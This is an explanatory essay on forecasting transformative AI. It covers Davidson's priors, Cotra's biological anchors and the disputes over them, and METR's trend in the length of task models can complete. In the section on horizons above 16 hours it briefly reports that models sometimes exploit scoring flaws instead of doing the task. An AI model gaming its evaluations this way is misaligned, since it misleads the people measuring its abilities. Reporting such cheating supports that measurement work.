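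In his overall estimate, Davidson gave equal initial weight to all three ways of counting and a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. He put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and at 20% by 2100. He also calculated that the 2036 figure would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. The drop is large because computing power and research were growing so fast that the five years to the end of 2025 contained many attempts.

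### What critics reject

One reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's summary of his work, defended Laplace's rule. The reader argued that the Dartmouth participants really were extremely optimistic, and that after so many years it hardly matters whether an attempt lasts a day or a year. Davidson answered that the length stops mattering only once the rule has already been badly wrong, because by then AGI should, according to the rule, have arrived long ago. Someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule should have been more than 90% sure by 2020 that it is impossible, because the rule made success by then so likely.

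The same reader suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it, so a low starting chance may already reflect the failures that the formula then uses to lower it further. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all work. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of starting chance, in which case his estimates are too low.

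Another objection is that the record of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe an early AGI that had killed everyone. With a k of 300 this makes little difference, because ignoring all 70 failures raises the ten-year chance only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, rejected the idea that a "first trial" could have a sensible probability and called the approach useless. Treating 1957 as a fair attempt at AGI is unrealistic, because researchers had barely started. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. After he adjusted them to give the same chance of success in the first century, they raised the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. The unrealistic assumption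 therefore affects the estimate less than the choice of k, for which the evidence is poor.

The method's biggest limitation, which Davidson built in on purpose, is that the person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do. A year in which AI learns to write working software therefore counts as a failure, exactly like a year in which nothing happens. Taken alone, the simple version with a k of 300 gives a median date of 2395, and each year without AGI moves that date later.

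The 2.6% is therefore a starting point, which a forecaster can adjust using evidence about AI itself. Raising it to 50% requires evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Someone who names a year in the next decade without such evidence is asking readers to ignore the base rate.

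## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on computers, which Davidson's isolated person knows nothing about. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

Moravec and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Training one takes far more computing in total, because engineers have to adjust a neural network over billions or trillions of examples to make it useful. Cotra compared the computing needed for training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, such as all the computing a person's brain does as the person grows up. She then estimated when the largest training budgets would buy enough computing.

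Cotra posted the report in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share its charts widely because Open Philanthropy had not adopted its conclusions. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast he knew of, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

### The six anchors

All the estimates below assume the methods of 2020. They are measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10^23 operations.

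| Anchor | Comparison | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
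| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | More than any anchor predicts | 10% |

The three horizon cases carry most of the weight. They share one calculation, which for the medium horizon goes as follows.

1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra guessed that human designs would be about a tenth as efficient, so a transformative model would need 10^16.
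2. Judging by existing networks, a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. Larger networks need more examples. Cotra's rule was 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, which gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter.
4. Each example lasts about 32,000 seconds of the model's experience.
5. Multiplying the speed, the length of an example and the number of examples gives 2 × 10^35 operations.

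Cotra's published median is about a seventh of this, since she combined whole probability distributions instead of single numbers.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a training example, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Trainers can check a next-word prediction immediately, but they might have to wait years to judge how well a model runs a company. The effective horizon length differs from the time horizon, which is the length of task a finished model can complete.

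Cotra saw a good argument for long horizons. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution took many generations to produce that ability, testing each animal over months or years. But trainers may be able to use shorter horizons by rewarding steps whose benefits come later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra estimated that a typical game lasts twenty.

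The other anchors rest on rougher comparisons. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, which comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes.

To estimate evolution's total computation, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations.

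The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution produced the brain from only 750 million bytes of DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. She calculated that if they could, about $2 million would have been enough to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person, but nobody had trained one.

She also gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 operations, and reduced it for those up to 10^27, reasoning that if that were enough, a company would already have paid for such a valuable model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and helps explain its low weight. The argument assumes that companies knew what they could buy. The boom in AI spending since then suggests that in 2020 they were overlooking many valuable opportunities, though not a transformative model at that price.

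### From operations to a date

Three trends determine when training becomes affordable.

- **Algorithms.** Researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. Cotra assumed that requirements would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and that each anchor had a limit. For the medium horizon, they would halve every two years until they had fallen a thousandfold.
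- **Hardware prices.** A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, and this would double every 2.5 years.
- **Willingness to spend.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy.

Combining these for the medium horizon gives the following figures, in 2020 dollars.

| Year | Operations required | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Operations affordable |
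|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 2 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 |
| 2044 | 3 × 10^31 | 8 × 10^19 | $430 billion | 3 × 10^31 |

The budget meets the median requirement in about 2044. The same calculation gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2042 for the genome, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. The first and last dates are fifty years apart, although the requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion.

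Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter for the medium horizon.

| Change | Affordable in |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Examples are a thousand times shorter | 2035 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year, with the same limit | 2044 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year, with no limit | 2032 |

Faster algorithmic progress does not change the forecast by itself. In Cotra's original numbers, researchers reach the thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress by 2040 and then wait for money and chips. Reaching it in 2026 would only lengthen the wait. Her limit therefore mattered as much as her estimate of the speed of progress, though critics have mostly discussed the speed.

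### One distribution from six anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a broad probability distribution, combined the distributions using the weights, and calculated the probability that the requirement would be affordable in each year. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all the anchors were too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

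The overall median is later than 2044 because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require far more compute than the medium-horizon anchor. By 2044 they contribute almost no probability, and the lighter anchors have not yet contributed all of theirs.

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She gave "none of these" 10% but thought 25% was defensible. She gave an 80% chance that the compute required by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone might put that chance at only one-third. Someone who did would expect transformative AI decades later than she did, if at all.

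Roodman, whose growth model appeared the same year, mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Cotra treated the anchors as competing hypotheses, each with some chance of being right. A forecaster could instead treat them as separate measurements of one unknown number and average them, giving more precise measurements more weight. If two equally uncertain anchors give 10^31 and 10^38, Cotra's method keeps both possibilities open, while averaging puts the best estimate at about 3 × 10^34, which neither anchor supports. Her method seems better here because the anchors are incompatible hypotheses about how training works, but it makes the median depend heavily on weights that nobody can measure.

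### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%.

Most of Cotra's reasons were arguments she could have made in 2020. Her bar was now more specific and somewhat lower, an AI that automates AI research. That research depends heavily on programming and other work with quick feedback. She also now thought a model might not need special training in how to learn, which made short horizons more plausible. She treated a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate case. She also took into account that useful AI would attract more investment and speed up research long before it was transformative.

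New evidence played a smaller part. Neural networks had kept improving as they grew, sometimes surprisingly fast. Cotra also corrected a mistake that had made her dates too late. She had based her 2020 prices on an older chip and so underestimated how much computing a dollar bought.

Cotra was reasonable to change her mind, but if rethinking much the same evidence can move the median by ten years, her original distribution probably understated the uncertainty about the model itself.

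### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in December 2021, partly to attack Cotra's report. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI system needs. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

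Yudkowsky expected the first human-level AI to use methods that nobody had yet invented, so he thought that estimating the computation needed with 2020 methods would not show when it would arrive. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in that computation. He thought researchers would find a different approach before anyone used 10^34 operations on the old one, so he expected AI sooner than her median forecast.

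Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was thirty years away, like many earlier predictions. In his essay's invented conversation, Open Philanthropy answers that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. This is a fair reply to the charge that the predicted date keeps moving later, but Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. *Bio Anchors* paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AI thirty years away, and it will be just as uninformative.

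In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, defended Cotra's choice of measure. He argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labor in AI by only a few, so computing was the biggest source of change and forecasters should give it the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that a steady supply of labor still produces new algorithms, some of which do things the old ones can't do at any scale. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, which followed simple scripts in the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however much computing it had.

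Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that they could be reconciled if each algorithm improves with more computing up to some point and then mostly stops, while new algorithms keep the trend going by making larger amounts of computing useful. If researchers always find the next algorithm soon after they can afford to use it, the trend in computing still predicts progress. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship would hold across such different algorithms.

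### Karnofsky's bound

Karnofsky thought that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly didn't make about how people would develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the report had most of the specific weaknesses people had raised, but he used its estimates to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive.

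Treating 2052 as an upper bound answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Suppose that training a very large network of the 2020 type would work, and that somebody could afford it by 2052. If researchers invent a better method first, transformative AI arrives earlier, and 2052 is wrong as a prediction but still correct as an upper bound.

The limit depends on the first supposition. Kosoy's question about ELIZA applies here, since a future researcher might see the networks of 2020 as we now see ELIZA. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers this possibility, but she had little evidence for that number.

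An upper bound is also more useful for some decisions than for others. A foundation deciding in 2021 whether to spend money on AI needed to know only that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a few decades. An upper bound of 2052 is less useful to someone deciding how quickly to prepare, because it doesn't show whether transformative AI is more likely in 2030 or 2050.

Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, under the subtitle "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", and didn't say which side was right.

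### Computing and money since 2020

Cotra's forecasts for the largest training run of 2025 were accurate to within about a factor of two. She expected it to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, at a cost of roughly $500 million.

Cotra's growth rates look much too low. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared her inputs with estimates based on Epoch's data. The first column below follows from her assumptions for the years after 2025.

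| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumptions | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training run | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Both together | 2.3 to 2.6 times | 10.7 times |

Other sources give similar totals. *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's revision of a later model by Davidson, puts the growth at about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the original model. The economist Chad Jones put it at about 10 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). (Alexander gives the rate that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6, but this seems to be Epoch's figure for computing alone.)

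Alexander blames the error mostly on algorithms, but by the table's figures they account for only a little more than half of it, measured in doublings. The rest comes from computing. He thought Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but that she had left out the length of training runs, which companies have extended.

Spending may explain more than he suggests. Cotra expected the largest training budget to grow by about 40% a year after 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total spending on computing grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's grew about threefold a year. These totals also cover experiments and running models for customers, but if they kept growing this fast, a training budget growing at 40% a year would soon be a tiny share of them.

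With the later growth rates and no limit on algorithmic progress, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2030 instead of 2044. Crox's revision of Davidson's model also gives 2030. The dates match partly because both calculations use Epoch's growth rates and Davidson based his model on Cotra's.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander quotes Cotra's warning that, of the four main parts of her model, she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She relied mainly on the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implies that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.7 each year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model has yet performed.

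Alexander explains that later research found the opposite pattern. Progress looks slow on an easy task, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and up to ten times as fast on a hard one.

Published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency now range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they count different things. The low estimates come from comparing models while trying to isolate the effect of better training methods. The high ones come from measuring how much less computing a newer model needs to match an older one, whatever the reason. That includes better training data, which a company may get from the outputs of a larger model that somebody else has already paid to train.

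Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, described a chess experiment in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. It shows that whether hardware or software seems more important depends on the level of play being targeted. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, it could have won for much less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware seems to have contributed more. But if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, software seems far more important, because the old programs hardly benefit from so much extra computing power.

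The high figures give an implausible result when applied to Cotra's forecast. If algorithms had become 60 times as efficient each year, they would have become almost a billion times as efficient between 2020 and 2025. Grok 4 would then have been equivalent to a model trained with 4 × 10^35 operations using 2020 methods, which is more than ten times the medium-horizon median. Yet Grok 4 didn't transform the economy. Either the anchors are far too low, or catching up with existing models is much easier than making a transformative one. The second explanation seems more likely, because a company that is catching up already knows that its goal is possible and can learn from the leader.

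If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, the most optimistic one, which now looks too low, as Cotra expected. If effective training compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, the largest models will pass the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2027. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived a few years after that, it would be evidence against the short-horizon anchor too.

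Alexander considers the short horizon already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative. But he confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of its training examples. Companies trained their models largely to predict the next word, a task with an extremely short horizon, and some of that skill carried over to much longer tasks. If anything, this is evidence for short horizons.

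### Was the method sound?

In his retrospective, Alexander gives both Yudkowsky and Cotra some credit. He thinks Yudkowsky was right that transformative AI would probably come before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had expected researchers either to succeed quickly with existing methods or to find new ones, and so far most of the progress has come from existing methods. Alexander doesn't think any advance since 2020, including training models to reason at length before answering, was the kind of break that would make Cotra's measure useless. Her assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable has therefore mostly held.

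*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects this compromise and argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. Multiplying budgets by chip prices is easy compared with estimating how much computing transformative AI needs, and the reply holds that Cotra got that estimate seriously wrong.

Nobody can confirm that last claim yet, because no one has trained a transformative model. The errors people can check are in the growth rates. Still, the reply is right that faster growth can't make the forecast sound if the threshold is meaningless. The medium horizon now gives 2030, which many forecasters find plausible, but that doesn't validate the anchor, since a threshold a thousand times higher would give about 2033.

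Some critics had noticed early that the forecast's assumed rates of progress were a weak point. Alexander recalls that the blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole forecast depended on Moore's law, and mentioned in passing that the algorithmic estimate rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra was overconfident because she had used single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. Her estimate of the required computation spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, but she allowed no uncertainty about these rates. If she had allowed for it, the model would have given more probability to early dates, and she might have noticed how much the forecast depended on the part she had studied least.

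A deeper worry is that people choose inputs to suit the date they already believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, remembers replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why the model's users don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

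A reader can't tell from the final date which of them is right. But because Cotra published her inputs, Crox and others could replace her growth rates with measured ones. They can't yet do the same for the anchor weights, which are still a matter of judgment.

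## METR's trend in task length

Cotra estimated how much computing a future model would need, whereas METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what existing models can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasters now extrapolate this trend, and some, including the AI Futures Project, use it as an input to larger forecasting models.

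### How METR measures a time horizon

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically. The original 170 take people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out a certain type of file from a list of four takes three seconds, for example, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
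3. A model attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time t, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

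The table shows some of the models that set the trend. The first five values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated its results with 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
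| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes it but the five January figures don't, so the table slightly understates the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

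### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to tasks of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. Reaching that length from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The dates below count those doublings from the model's release in early February 2026.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
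| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Early January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | April 2028 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029. Their 80% range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 in one part of the paper and to mid-2031 in another. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date before that range, because the newer models are ahead of the old trend line. The range covered noise in the data but not the possibility that the trend would change or that the tasks were unlike real work, which the researchers considered larger sources of uncertainty.

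The fit's starting year matters because growth in horizons seems to have sped up around 2024. A fit that starts in 2019 includes years when developers trained models very differently, while one that starts in 2024 relies on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven models.

The recent rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Changes like these shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89.

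Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between these trends when she made her forecasts for 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative.

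A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think the faster growth will last. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had sped up, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. If the speedup came from adopting that kind of training, growth could slow once the easy improvements run out.

The trend could also speed up further if AI helps to build better AI. In a November 2026 report described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was by then responsible for most of the acceleration. That estimate uses a general index of capabilities, so it doesn't translate directly into a doubling time for task length.

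### Succeeding half the time

A model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and few employers would keep a programmer with that failure rate. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. These were four to six times shorter but doubled about as fast. For Opus 4.6, METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success on month-long tasks adds more than three doublings to the growth needed and moves the three dates in the table to late 2027, late summer 2028 and early 2030.

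*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores whether success falls with task length simply because a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If so, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

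A model that succeeds half the time can still be useful if people can easily check its work and run it again. But rerunning it helps less than the 50% figure suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, so rerunning it helps only with the remaining third.

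### Other curves

Critics have questioned both the curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task and the curve that shows the horizon over time.

*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the way METR estimates a model's time horizon. In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. METR's curve can't fit such a sudden drop, and it gave a horizon of 59 minutes. The critique adds that only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours.

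In March, METR found that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR then tried several other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

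Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data to test whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. Their model let the difficulty of tasks rise unevenly with the time they take humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

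This is a problem for fits that start in 2023 or 2024, because GPT-4's horizon was inside the flat region and some of the rapid growth in later models' horizons came from crossing that region. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and the horizon doubled about every 97 days from that model to Opus 4.6, so the flat region can't explain all of the recent speed. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

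The other dispute is whether that growth will level off in an S-curve. METR rejects this fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part. Both points are right, but neither rules out an S-curve. When an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, it is only one doubling below the exponential curve it first followed. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three doublings, so growth could already be slowing without METR being able to detect it.

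Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues noted that an artificial general intelligence might have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In their 2025 data, however, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### Estimated human times

In METR's January suite, 31 tasks take eight hours or more. METR timed people successfully on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to have the largest upward errors. This inflates the time horizons of the best models.

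A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model did very well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

These problems delay the predicted date by only a few months.

| Change to the estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
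|---|---|---|
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3 months |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 3 months |
| Both | 5.3 hours | 5 months |

The choice of people to time matters more. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. METR's "month-long" task is therefore one that would take a newcomer a month, while someone who knows the project might finish it in one to four working days. If a forecaster means a month of an experienced employee's work, the threshold is 5 to 18 times higher, which adds 10 to 18 months at 131 days per doubling.

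### Above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, and the best models could already do most of them. METR's February progress report had called the tasks "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Extended to month-long tasks, the curve for Opus 4.6 implies about a 17% chance of success, but METR had no tasks that long to check this.

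Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs. The measured horizon is longer if runs with cheating count as successes rather than failures, and METR got three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by counting them in different ways.

On November 20, 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found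 none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Other domains and real work

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looks beyond METR's own tasks. Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. This is good evidence that the trend isn't limited to METR's software tasks. But like those tasks, these tests have answers that are easy to check, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

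Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend applies to real work partly by scoring their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate as on cleaner ones. If this is true of real work too, the trend shows roughly how fast models are improving at it but overstates the length of task they can complete at any given date.

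Since September 2026, OpenAI has published success rates for AI agents on its researchers' actual work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these figures.

| Length of task for a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. At that rate, agents would reach 167 hours around mid-2029. This rough calculation uses two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon on real research is growing quickly from a much lower level than on METR's tasks.

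Results are worse at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures above fit this, since by the same rough calculation the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

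Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. Naam accepts that an expert may need only a tenth of the time METR lists for a task, but that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. His comparison is a strong objection to treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence that progress will remain slow, because it covers only a few months and two companies.

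### The missing threshold

Forecasters can use METR's trend to estimate when the horizon might reach a certain length, but they need other grounds for deciding what length would make AI transformative. Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that if an AI could outperform most knowledgeable people who were given a month for any task, it would surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take roughly a month to start becoming useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

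The first reason concerns an AI that can do month-long tasks of every kind, but METR's extrapolation covers only software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues pointed out this difference and claimed only that they couldn't rule out such a system being transformative. The second reason is an analogy with people, but an AI might complete a well-specified month-long project without being able to learn from conversations with colleagues what an employer wants.

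METR also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, and AI has not automated all jobs. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a working year of 2,000 hours instead of a working month has to add 3.6 doublings, which take about 10 months at the fastest of the three rates and two years at the slowest.

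## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

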